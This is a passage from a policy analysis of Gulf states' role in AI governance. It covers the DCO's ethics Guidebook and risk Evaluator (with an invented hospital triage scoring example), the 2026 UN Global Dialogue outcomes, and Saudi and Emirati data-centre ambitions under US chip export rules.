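The map makes vague principles easier to apply. For fairness, the Evaluator's guidance lists specific problems to look for, such as a system that performs worse for some groups or uses "discriminatory proxy variables". A postcode, for example, can act as a proxy for ethnicity. One chart in the guidance lists the same three risks, including gaps in audit trails, under both transparency and accountability, which looks like a copying error.

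None of the principles deals directly with the most advanced models. Cybersecurity appears under privacy, as a way to protect people's data. An AI system that could help someone attack a power grid would be hard to place in any of the six categories. The DCO wrote the principles mainly for governments that buy and use AI. Few of its members are likely to train one of the most advanced models soon, but they could still be the target of such an attack.

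#### The three templates

The Guidebook includes templates for a national AI law, for public procurement of AI systems, and for human rights impact assessments. A law applies to everyone in the country, while a procurement document applies to one purchase and the company that wins the contract. In an impact assessment, officials study whose rights an AI system could harm and how to prevent that, ideally before they buy or build it.

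Templates save small governments drafting time and the cost of specialist lawyers. They can also spread mistakes. A bad definition of "AI system" in the model law could end up in several countries' legislation and take years to correct.

### The AI Ethics Evaluator

The Guidebook refers readers to the Evaluator, the most concrete of the DCO's tools. The Evaluator is an online questionnaire that gives a score for each of the six risk categories and then recommends safeguards. The DCO unveiled it in July 2025 at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, according to Cyprus Mail's *DCO unveils AI-REAL Toolkit at G20 to advance responsible AI adoption* (2025).

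Users first say whether they are developers, who create and train AI systems, or deployers, who use them in their work. Developers answer questions about design and technical choices, and deployers about operation and the effects on people. Users also enter their country, the type of technology, the data it processes and the field they work in. These details, which the DCO collects for statistics, do not change the questions. A hospital deploying a diagnostic system therefore gets the same questionnaire as a shop deploying a chatbot, although either can mark a question as not applicable.

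The answers give two ratings in each category. Severity runs from 1 (minimal impact) to 5 (critical), and likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain). One sample question asks for the most sensitive type of decision the system makes, with five options from basic data processing up to decisions that affect fundamental rights. The Evaluator averages the severity ratings in a category, averages the likelihood ratings, and multiplies the two:

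risk score = average severity × average likelihood

The result lies between 1 and 25. A score of 1 or 2 is low, above 2 and up to 9 is medium, and above 9 is high. In the DCO's privacy example, a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 3 give 12, which is high.

A radar chart then shows the six scores, with the worst categories furthest from the centre. The DCO also gives an overall rating but tells users to go by the separate categories, because "excellence in one area cannot compensate for deficiencies in another".

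The recommendations cover system design, testing, data management, day-to-day controls, documentation and later updates. They get stricter with the score. At low risk, users should check that existing controls still work. At medium risk they should add controls and monitoring, and at high risk they should have comprehensive controls and rigorous oversight. The DCO also recommends repeating the assessment:

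| Risk level | Full assessment | Quick review | After a significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Every 6 months | Every 2 months | Immediately |
| Medium | Every 12 months | Every 4 months | Within 1 month |
| Low | Every 18 months | Every 6 months | Within 2 months |

### Illustration: a ministry buys a hospital triage tool

Suppose the health ministry of a DCO member wants an AI tool for the emergency departments of its 20 public hospitals. The tool uses each patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure to suggest who should see a doctor first. The case and all the ratings below are invented.

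#### Choosing the levers

The ministry could begin by publishing advice that nurses should treat the ranking as a suggestion and overrule it when they disagree. This would cost little and could start next month. But a tired nurse in a crowded department at three in the morning may well follow the ranking anyway, and nobody would know.

A medium lever would be conditions in the purchase contract. The supplier would have to test the tool on local patient records, report its errors by sex, age and language, keep a log of every ranking, and fix serious faults within a set time or lose part of its fee. The Guidebook's procurement template should help most here. These conditions would not cover private hospitals or a public hospital that gets a similar tool free from a donor.

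To reach those, the ministry would need a hard lever, such as a law that bans unlicensed triage software and gives patients a right to a human decision. It would also need a regulator who can judge whether the software deserves a licence. That could take years, so it would probably make sense to carry out the human rights impact assessment first, write its findings into the contract, and use what the hospitals learn to draft the law.

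#### Scoring the risks

The ministry fills in the deployer's questionnaire and gets these averages:

| Risk category | Main worry | Severity | Likelihood | Score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability and oversight | Nurses stop checking the ranking | 4 | 3 | 12 | High |
| Transparency | Patients don't know why they are waiting | 3 | 3 | 9 | Medium |
| Discrimination | The developer trained it on another country's patients | 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 | High |
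| Privacy | Health records leak | 4 | 2 | 8 | Medium |
| Environment | Energy use | 1 | 2 | 2 | Low |
| Human welfare | Staff lose the skill of triage | 3 | 2 | 6 | Medium |

Discrimination and accountability stand out on the radar chart. The ministry would focus on testing the tool with local patients and making sure nurses actually check it. The DCO does not explain which reassessment timetable applies to a system with mixed scores, but it is safer to use the worst score and reassess every six months.

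The supplier should fill in the developer's questionnaire too. It might rate the likelihood of discrimination at 1 because the tool did well with patients in its home country. The ministry could use the gap between that 1 and its own 3 to decide which evidence to demand before it signs.

#### Where the scoring can mislead

The results depend heavily on judgement. If the ministry rated the likelihood of discrimination at 2 instead of 3, the score would fall from 13.5 to 9 and the level from high to medium. An official whose minister has already announced the purchase has a reason to choose 2, and no outsider checks the answers.

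Averaging can also hide a serious problem. For example, a tool might be rated on three questions about discrimination. On the first, it regularly misses heart attacks in women, so severity and likelihood are both 5. On the other two, both ratings are 1. Severity and likelihood then each average 7/3, or about 2.3, and the score is 5.4, which is only medium. The first problem alone would score 25. The DCO does not let a good score in one category make up for a bad one in another, but its formula lets good ratings make up for bad ones within a category.

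Multiplying severity by likelihood can rank a rare disaster below a frequent minor problem. A failure that shuts down triage in all 20 hospitals at once might have a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 1, which gives a score of 5, or medium. A minor glitch that happens every day, with a severity of 2 and a likelihood of 5, scores 10, or high, although most hospitals would worry more about the shutdown.

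A tool that works equally badly for everyone may not stand out either. If it misses one in ten heart attacks in both men and women, there is no discrimination to report, and no category specifically covers accuracy. The DCO acknowledges that AI systems may need separate assessments of safety and performance. For a triage tool, the ministry should do those first.

The Evaluator is still useful because it would prompt a busy official to ask about women's heart attacks, which a sales presentation might not. But a high score leads to more recommendations rather than a decision against buying, so the ministry has to decide for itself when a risk is unacceptable.

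### How much of it is new

Governments already have plenty of advice of this kind. The OECD has a 2026 policy toolkit, and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) has one on human rights. The Digital Regulation Platform's *A guide towards collaborative AI frameworks* offers practical help to policymakers, regulators and public-sector leaders building a national framework. It too starts with concepts, then covers risks and principles, and ends with practice.

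The Guidebook's range of levers is familiar. The World Bank's categories of soft and hard law cover most of them, and the OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* groups binding and non-binding measures together as guardrails. The OECD report also gives more weight than the DCO's summary to what it calls enablers, such as good data and infrastructure.

Advice tailored to a country's maturity also predates the Guidebook. UNESCO is using its method for assessing how ready a country is to apply its recommendation on AI ethics in more than 80 countries, according to Digital Watch's *AI That Empowers Safety Growth and Social Inclusion in Action*. That is five times the DCO's membership. A government could use UNESCO's assessment to choose suitable measures from the Guidebook, and ICAIRE's link to UNESCO would make it fairly easy to combine the two.

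The strongest comparison for assessing one AI system's effects on human rights is HUDERIA, a method that a Council of Europe committee adopted in November 2024. It has four parts: an analysis of the context, consultation with the people affected, an assessment of risks and impacts, and a plan to reduce them. Assessors consider how likely a harm is, how serious it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be undone.

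In the triage case, a ministry using HUDERIA would talk to patients and nurses before rating anything, and might learn that many patients describe chest pain in a dialect the tool does not know. It would also ask whether each harm is reversible, which distinguishes a death from a long wait with a sprained ankle. The Evaluator combines all of this in a single severity rating that the ministry fills in at its desk, which is much quicker. A ministry with 50 systems to check could sensibly put all of them through the Evaluator and use the full HUDERIA process only for the worst five.

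HUDERIA is also voluntary, but it supports the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that requires its parties to assess and reduce risks to human rights. The DCO's tools are not tied to a treaty, though Bahrain's proposal might eventually provide one.

The DCO mainly contributes by putting a draft law, a procurement document and an impact assessment in one manual, and tying them to principles that all its members have already adopted. This could be more useful than an original idea to an official in Djibouti or The Gambia who needs a first draft quickly.

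The shared membership may matter more in the long run. The DCO wants its members' AI rules to be compatible. If Jordan, Ghana and Bahrain used the same procurement template, a supplier could prepare one set of test results for all three. It would also find it harder to refuse conditions shared by several customers than conditions set by one small country. But the DCO also advertises the Guidebook as adaptable to national circumstances, and the more each government changes the templates, the smaller these benefits will be.

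### The case for and against voluntary guidance

The Guidebook is not binding. Ministers endorsed it in Kuwait in February, but that does not oblige them to pass the model law or use the procurement template. The DCO says the Evaluator's results are for information only, are not official policy, and do not replace legal advice.

The best argument for a voluntary manual is that the DCO could hardly have produced a binding one. Its members would all have had to agree, and their laws differ widely. Greece and Cyprus must already follow the European Union's AI Act, while other members are still writing their first AI strategy. A binding code would probably have taken years and contained little. The voluntary manual was ready sixteen months after members adopted the principles.

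Voluntary guidance can also become binding, for example when a parliament passes a version of the model law or when both sides sign a contract that includes a procurement clause. The DCO's finding that countries build strict rules on softer principles gives this argument some support, but it does not show that the principles caused the rules. Governments that care about AI risks may simply adopt both.

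A manual also has some advantage over a law because a secretariat can correct it in a few months, whereas a bad law may last for decades. AI changes quickly, and a rule written for chatbots in 2023 would fit badly with systems that now carry out long tasks alone.

One objection to the Guidebook is that the governments it most needs to restrain are the least likely to use it. It will help a careful ministry improve its contracts, but a ministry that wants to use AI to watch journalists can ignore it and still tell visitors that its country has adopted seven ethical principles. Journalists in that country cannot enforce the Guidebook in court. This is a particular weakness when the state itself deploys the system, because the officials who would assess the risk are the ones who want the system.

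On the same panel as AlYahya, Kitty van der Heijden of UNICEF called for mandatory child rights impact assessments whenever governments build AI into services that children depend on, including health, education and welfare. Governments could use the Guidebook's template for such an assessment, but the Guidebook lets them decide whether to carry one out. A speaker for the engineers' association IEEE cited the Scientific Panel's finding that AI developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification. The Evaluator has the same flaw because its users grade themselves.

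A manual also provides only part of the capacity that AlYahya says is missing. The DCO's *Ethical AI* page mentions a training course alongside the Guidebook, which should help. But neither funds inspectors, and a country that copied the model law without hiring anyone to enforce it would just have another set of principles.

A government can make parts of the Guidebook compulsory for itself without a treaty or even a new law, which makes the choice between voluntary and binding rules less stark. A cabinet could order its ministries to use the procurement template for every AI purchase above, say, $100,000 and to publish the impact assessment before signing the contract. This would not stop a government determined to abuse AI, but it would give patients, journalists and opposition politicians a document they could use to challenge it, and it would put very little burden on a government that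 means to keep the commitments it signed.

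## What followed between July and December 2026

The Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, published their summary on 8 September 2026, two months after the Geneva meeting closed. The summary is 18 pages long, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The co-chairs saw four areas of "emerging convergence". Capacity building is prominent among them, but they do not include a right to AI, a shift to governing outcomes, an international judiciary or a treaty.

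### What the co-chairs took from Geneva

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the four areas. The first is that AI can do a great deal for development if governments weigh the risks and "capacity, not access alone, is built". The second is that gaps in connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions still shape which countries can develop and govern AI, and that closing them takes sustained investment. The third is respect for human rights, especially the protection of children. The fourth is that nobody can govern AI alone, so governments should connect their existing initiatives, with the UN as a meeting place.

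The table compares these areas with the Gulf ministers' proposals, including one that the Emirati state news agency WAM attributed to Al Olama.

| Gulf proposal | Closest point in the four areas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access to AI as a human right (Saudi Arabia) | "Capacity, not access alone" | Not adopted |
| Governing outcomes instead of models (UAE, according to WAM) | Human rights "throughout the AI life cycle" | Not adopted, since the life cycle includes building the model as well as using it |
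| An independent judiciary (UAE) | The UN as a "convening platform" | Not adopted |
| Less concentration of compute (Saudi Arabia, UAE) | Persistent gaps in computing power | Adopted in general terms |
| National rules that work together (Qatar) | "Inclusive and interoperable approaches" | Adopted in general terms |
| A study of a treaty (Bahrain) | Coherence among existing initiatives | Not adopted |

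The co-chairs may mention one of the rejected ideas elsewhere in the document as a delegation's view, but that would be much less than convergence.

The Gulf states can't take much credit for the points that were included. Capacity building was the governments' first priority before the meeting, and interoperability was one of the Dialogue's seven subjects from the start. According to CADE, the co-chairs also stressed that developing countries need the ability to shape and govern AI. Deemah AlYahya, the DCO's secretary-general, made a similar point to her panel, but so had the Scientific Panel that same morning.

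Saudi Arabia has a stronger claim in the practical work. The Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, the subject of Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026), began as a Saudi and Kenyan initiative. But it joins many existing programmes. On 7 July three UN agencies launched new pages on the UN AI Resource Hub, a website that lists the UN's AI projects, to help governments find training and fellowships. A UNESCO official told the plenary that 66 UN bodies were running 623 initiatives, only 87 of which involved more than one body, according to the United Nations transcript. The catalogue listed 508 AI tools and 498 research products, but only 152 items for training and reporting on results combined.

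To meet a real need, the network would therefore have to train officials rather than mostly publish more toolkits. It is unclear how many people its centres have trained together since July.

### Why access did better than the right to it

The co-chairs' phrase "capacity, not access alone" reads almost like an answer to Al-Swaha, though they may not have had him in mind. The word "right" may not have helped him either. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reviewed the written statements and found that governments disagree about whether human rights should be the basis for governing AI. The statement of the Group of 77 and China doesn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The statements of Japan, Türkiye and the group of states that promotes AI capacity building don't mention human rights either.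 The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to international human rights law, though Uruguay did so only when it spoke for itself, not when it delivered the Group of 77's statement.

The same scholars think that universal access to AI, and the ability to govern it, is the one recurring theme that "could actually deliver some commitments". If they are right, Al-Swaha attached a divisive legal term to a popular goal. He might get further by dropping the term and proposing something governments can check, such as a fixed amount of computing time for universities in the poorest countries at a published price. But citizens would then lose an argument against their own government when it blocks a service.

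His complaint that two countries hold most of the world's compute remains unanswered. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that linking existing initiatives, the approach that came out of Geneva, cannot counter the technological dominance of the United States and China. Linking them could still strengthen other countries' collective position, for example through shared safety baselines. It favours governments that already have an initiative to link, such as Saudi Arabia, which has ICAIRE and hosts the DCO, and Qatar, which has its new ethics alliance.

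### The UAE in Lisbon and New York

On 16 July the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan ran a WAM report under a headline about the UAE strengthening its international presence in AI governance at a UN conference in Lisbon. The event, hosted by Nova University, was the annual conference of the Academic Council on the United Nations System, an association of people who study the UN. The UAE's part consisted of one research paper, presented by Mohammed Salem, the country's alternate representative to the International Civil Aviation Organization.

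In the paper, Salem proposed a framework in which international organisations make full use of technical experts while governments keep the power to decide. WAM compared this with the way the UN is now organising its work on AI, and with civil aviation, where specialists draft technical standards and a council of governments adopts them. A country that cannot comply has to tell ICAO how its own rules differ.

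The aviation model depends on airlines needing permission to land abroad, which lets other countries turn away unsafe planes. An AI company can serve foreign customers over the internet without sending anything across a border that an inspector could stop. Governments would need another point of control, such as chips, data centres or their own purchasing.

Salem's framework is also hard to reconcile with the independent judiciary that Al Olama had called for ten days earlier. A court with real power over AI would take away some decisions that Salem wanted governments to keep. One official's research paper is not Emirati policy, but WAM presented it as part of the country's contribution to the subject.

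It is unclear what the UAE did on AI at the General Assembly in New York in September 2026, or whether it made any commitment there.

### The ethics forum in Riyadh

The UNESCO forum to which SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, had invited officials in Geneva took place in Riyadh in September. It was the fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, a series that began in 2022, and SDAIA organised it with UNESCO and ICAIRE. In July, Arab News' *Registration opens for AI ethics forum in Riyadh* (2026) had given the dates as 14 to 17 September. The Saudi business daily Al Eqtisadiah reported that the forum began on Monday 14 September, but Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) put the opening on Tuesday. The organisers probably held some sessions on Monday and the formal ceremony on Tuesday.

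Xinhua's Arabic service reported that about 1,200 people took part, with more than 100 speakers in over 30 sessions and workshops. That is around 40% of the UN's lower attendance figure for the Dialogue, a good turnout for a meeting on one part of the same subject. UNESCO sent its deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, to the opening, and the ITU sent its deputy secretary-general, Tomas Lamanauskas. It is unclear whether the officials Alghamdi had invited in Geneva came.

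#### What Alghamdi presented

Alghamdi told the forum that concerns about the rapid development of advanced AI call for building on UNESCO's ethical principles with policies governments can carry out, tools for managing risk, and institutions able to use them. AlYahya had made much the same case for the Guidebook in July. Alghamdi also said that countries should start from common principles and adapt their policies to national priorities and "cultural contexts", repeating a theme of the Arab Group's statement in June.

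He then described what Saudi Arabia had done at home:

- a personal data protection law in 2021
- principles of AI ethics in 2022
- a national framework for managing AI risks, and AI ethics labels, in 2026
- basic AI training for more than a million people
- accreditation for more than 12,000 specialists

The risk framework and the labels are the most relevant to governance. The rest either predates the Dialogue or concerns education. The kingdom's seven ethical principles date from 2022, although Al Eqtisadiah's summary of its article suggests that the kingdom announced them at the forum.

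The Saudi principles include "reliability and safety", which has no direct equivalent among the DCO's seven. A hospital assessing a triage tool against the Saudi principles would have to ask whether the tool works, as well as whether it is fair, private and explainable.

#### What came out of it

The forum is good evidence that Saudi Arabia can bring UN agencies to Riyadh. But Saudi Arabia was planning it before the Dialogue met, so the forum did not result from the Dialogue. It is unclear whether participants agreed on a text, or whether any government promised money or new rules.

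Alghamdi's guests raised subjects that the Gulf ministers had avoided in July. Lamanauskas spoke about the effects of AI data centres on energy, water and the environment, and about growing concern over safety and control. He was speaking in a desert country that plans to build 6 gigawatts of data centres. Publishing a figure for how much water those centres will use would have been a more useful reply than stating another principle.

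### Al Olama on weapons

In October Al Olama spoke about AI in weapons, which the Dialogue does not cover. Christou (2026), in *'Minimise catastrophes': UAE's AI minister highlights dangers of autonomous arms*, reported that he wanted the major powers to reach a consensus on regulating AI in destructive systems and warned of the need for a united global strategy.

In Geneva he had proposed wider access, more infrastructure and international oversight as remedies for tyrannical AI. In October he looked to the few governments with the most military power. The two positions can be compatible, because an agreement on weapons will achieve little if the countries with the largest arsenals stay outside it. But the October position gives smaller countries a much less important role, and it depends on cooperation between governments that disagreed in Geneva about whether the UN should govern AI at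 all.

Al Olama's call for regulation may fall short of the ban Guterres had wanted in Geneva. Regulation could still allow a weapon to choose human targets under certain conditions, such as when it is far from any town.

It is also unclear where such talks would fit in the process that began in Geneva. As EJIL: Talk! pointed out, the statements there contained very little about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace and security.

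### The Guidebook and the Global Fund for AI

It is unclear whether any government has used the Guidebook since its launch. The DCO ministers' endorsement in February does not count as use. Better evidence would be a purchase contract that contains the Guidebook's clauses, a bill based on its model law, or an impact assessment that follows its template and is published by a ministry.

Five months is too short for most parliaments to pass a law, so the absence of one would mean little. But a ministry that was already planning in August to buy an AI system could have added the clauses to its contract by October. If the DCO wants to show that the Guidebook works, it could publish a few such contracts with the prices removed.

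Saudi Arabia would be an obvious first user of the Guidebook, since SDAIA and ICAIRE convened the launch with the DCO. But the kingdom has its own principles and, since this year, its own risk framework. If it relies on those at home, the Guidebook will mainly serve other members. That would be reasonable, since they need it more, but they would be harder to persuade that it has been properly tested.

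It is also unclear whether any Gulf state has pledged money to the Global Fund for AI. In July the fund was still only an idea, and Guterres had promised proposals for it, so a government may have wanted to see its rules first. The co-chairs' four areas of convergence call for "sustained investment" but do not name the fund or give an amount.

A contribution to the fund would give the UAE less control than the investments Al Olama mentioned in his speech. If the UAE puts $100 million into a data centre in Kenya, it can choose the site, partners and chip supplier, and may earn the money back. If it puts the same amount into the fund, other people decide whether to spend it in Kenya or Bolivia, and the UAE gets little except goodwill. A pledge to the fund is therefore a fairly good test of how much a donor wants shared control over AI, although a badly run fund could easily do less for Kenyans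 than a well-run data centre.

### Preparations for New York

On 16 October the President of the General Assembly appointed two ambassadors to the UN, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, as co-chairs of the second Dialogue, according to the UN's page for the 2027 session. The Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back-to-back with the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation for development. This should suit governments that care most about capacity building, because many of the officials who work on it will already be there.

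The Gulf states will not chair the session, so they have to make their case in the consultations beforehand. Those consultations have a harder task than the Geneva meeting did, because they are supposed to produce the "common understandings" that will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the first co-chairs as writing that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Disagreement over institutional forms hurts the prospects of Bahrain's treaty and of any international judiciary.

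The centre suggests using the Scientific Panel's work to guide the consultations. The Panel has begun publishing short thematic briefs, and its next annual report will come before the Dialogue in May. This approach could help Al-Swaha, whose complaint about the concentration of compute already matches the Panel's figures. The UAE's idea of governing by outcomes has less support in the Panel's work.

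Child protection may be the easiest subject to agree on. The Center on International Cooperation singled it out among the themes the first co-chairs highlighted, and the UAE had raised children's rights in its June statement. A Gulf government could act alone before May by refusing to buy AI for its schools from any company that has not signed the Child Safety Pledge Guterres proposed. It could then bring the signed contracts to New York.

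## What the Gulf states seek: four explanations tested

Analysts and officials give four main explanations for the Gulf states' interest in AI governance. These governments may want to act as brokers for countries without compute, to sell compute, to gain standing, or to keep the rules too weak to constrain them. The explanations overlap, because a country that sells compute also benefits from a good reputation, and almost any speech from Geneva fits all four. What a government pays for, gives up or accepts at home is better evidence. Most of that evidence concerns Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and it best fits the explanation that they want to sell compute.

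### Brokers for countries without compute

Layla Ali's *Middle Powers in a Multipolar World* (2025), an essay for the Gulf Research Center, argues for the first explanation. Ali writes that Gulf states have turned their location, money and diplomatic agility into influence, and now act as "brokers between competing powers" and hosts of global discussions.

Applied to AI, the argument is that most countries can't afford large data centres and many would rather not depend on one superpower. A Gulf state has the money and energy to build them and is on speaking terms with almost everybody, so it can pass the technology on and speak up for countries that lack it. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, sees the UAE as the builder of an "infrastructure node" for developing countries that don't want to inherit any single superpower's technology. In *UAE ditches oil for AI to build Global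 South tech 'bridge'*, Hussain describes the same ambition after the UAE left Opec and took delivery of advanced American chips.

Al Olama made the case himself in New Delhi on 19 February 2026, on a panel with Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026), he said the UAE is now one of the "haves" but remembers being poor before oil, and so invests in data centres and AI skills in Africa and Latin America. He compared his country to Switzerland in the Cold War, where rivals could discuss what was acceptable. He complained that only 20 or 25 countries had taken part in the G20's discussions of AI, and offered to help Latin America and the Caribbean be heard.

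Al Olama had presented the UAE as a meeting place for all camps, but Krishnan presented it as a model member of the American one. He said the United States wants to share its chips and models with allies, and that countries can choose whom to work with. But his example was that anyone building a model will be "training on NVIDIA or AMD", both American companies. He then called the AI partnership that the United States signed with the UAE in May 2025 "the template for many more to come".

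Bogantes described what a broker's clients might need. When Costa Rica began work on its AI strategy, only four of the 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean had one. She wanted richer countries to help build the basics, such as 5G networks, before they brought AI products. A good broker would therefore get Costa Rica things like cheaper compute or money with few conditions, which it could not get directly from a company such as Microsoft.

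This explanation would be weaker if the Gulf states sold mostly to rich customers and offered poorer countries ordinary commercial terms. The evidence so far is mixed but leans against it. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the UAE announced a $1 billion initiative for AI in Africa. That is a large sum for the countries concerned, but only a thirtieth of the cost of the first phase of the UAE's own AI campus. It is hard to establish how much of the money has reached Africa, and whether it comes as grants or as investments that Emirati companies will own.

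Neither government appears to have reserved any compute for poorer countries at a stated price. The known buyers of Saudi compute are from richer countries. Humain, the state-backed Saudi AI company, announced an 84-megawatt expansion in October that includes 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The first customer for its campus at Neom, on the Red Sea, is Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

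The explanation fits training and diplomacy better. Saudi Arabia's work with Kenya on the network of AI centres brought in governments that had no obvious commercial reason to join. But a network of training centres costs far less than a data centre, and its members do not have to give up any chips.

### Sellers of compute

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute said "compute is the new oil" in the BBC's *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. He argued that Gulf oil companies powered the last century's economy and that the region's AI firms now want to do the same with computing power. The Gulf has capital, sunshine, gas and empty land, and its governments can approve projects quickly. Many companies that need data centres are struggling to find enough electricity at home.

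Officials and executives talk openly about exports. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that Peng Xiao, who runs the Emirati AI company G42, presented AI services as a possible export business in October 2026. An analysis by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, describes Humain's planned infrastructure with AMD and Cisco as "explicitly geared to serve global markets". It also mentions a planned $5 billion data-centre zone on the Red Sea, whose backers are marketing it to European companies that want to rent chips by the hour at lower prices.

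A seller of this kind has good reasons to attend the Dialogue. If Kenya requires its hospitals to keep all their data in Kenya, they can't rent a server in Riyadh. If every country writes different safety rules, Humain has to prove compliance separately in each one. Calls for wider access and compatible rules would help poorer countries and also help Humain find customers.

#### What the two states are building

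The UAE's main project is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the UAE and US presidents launched in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 leads the project with American partners. The main Saudi builder is Humain, which belongs to the country's sovereign wealth fund. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) gives Humain's targets, and the table lists them alongside the largest individual projects.

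| Project | Planned size | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5 GW | First phase under construction; later phases likely to move to other sites |
| Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase | 1 GW | Buildings finished for the first 200 MW |
| Data centre in Ajman, UAE | 100 MW | Close to delivery |
| Humain's national programme | 1.9 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 | All Saudi data centres together had 467 MW in early 2026 |
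| Humain with Nvidia | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | First phase due in the last quarter of 2026 |
| Humain with Elon Musk's xAI | 500 MW | Announced in November 2025 |
| Hexagon, a Saudi government data centre | 480 MW | Part of SDAIA's infrastructure |

The planned sizes are much larger than anything running today. Nagraj (2026) reports in *UAE–US AI Campus* that G42's data-centre company, Khazna, finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi, 4% of the full campus, in December 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is only now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and machines. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promised 500 megawatts in 2026, which now looks unachievable.

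Saudi capacity has grown quickly from 68 megawatts in 2021, but Humain alone would have to build about 13 times the country's present total to reach its 2034 target. InDiplomacy gives Hexagon's capacity as 480 megawatts, which is more than the official total for the whole kingdom, so that is probably the site's planned full capacity.

Money is a constraint too. According to Hancock, the sovereign wealth fund wants its companies to rely less on the state, so Humain plans to sell shares to the public by 2029 and is seeking $2.5 billion from investors for more data centres. In November, Humain signed financing deals worth $667 million, as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported.

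The war with Iran changed the Emirati plan. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Six people then told Reuters that officials were revising the project (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The later phases will probably become a network of sites across the country, some of them underground, with interceptors against drones and missiles. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. Humain says the war has not delayed its timetable.

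At full size, the campus could also use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). A company competing for customers on cheap power has some reason not to volunteer the energy and water figures Guterres asked for.

#### What Washington asks in return

Both countries depend on American chips, and since 2023 they have needed American permission to buy the best ones. Washington feared that the chips would end up in China. Under the deal of May 2025, the United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025). For every dollar of chips that Emirati buyers import, the UAE agreed to invest a dollar in the United States, on which it may earn a return. The UAE also agreed to cut its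 AI ties with China.

In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement did not list. In the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), Soliman argued for publishing the requirements.

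The terms for the UAE eased on 10 July 2026, four days after Al Olama spoke in Geneva. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) contains the rule, which moves the UAE into A:5, the American export category for close partners. The benefits depend on who is buying:

| Buyer in the UAE | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
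| State-owned companies | Not covered by the agencies' approval |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle | No licence needed, and no expiry date |
| Everybody else | Licence needed, unless Washington adds them to the list |

If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they must apply to stay on the list. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American firms, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. G42 declined to comment. It removed equipment made by China's Huawei before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in 2024, and this year it began building a monitoring system for American officials.

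Saudi Arabia does not have A:5 status. Soliman told Hancock that Humain is bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for an arrangement like G42's.

Even the UAE's better terms depend on politics in Washington. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) reports that members of Congress renewed their push for bills to tighten chip controls after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, fell from power in November. In the same article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expects Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but check more carefully who uses the chips.

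The UAE's access to American AI chips is also a partisan issue. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale* links it to an Emirati investment of half a billion dollars in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, made four days before the inauguration. At a congressional hearing in February, the State Department's Jacob Helberg rejected the suggestion that access was given in return for the investment, saying that the United States wants to export its AI chips anyway. TNW notes that no improper conduct has been found. A future Democratic government might be less generous with that access.

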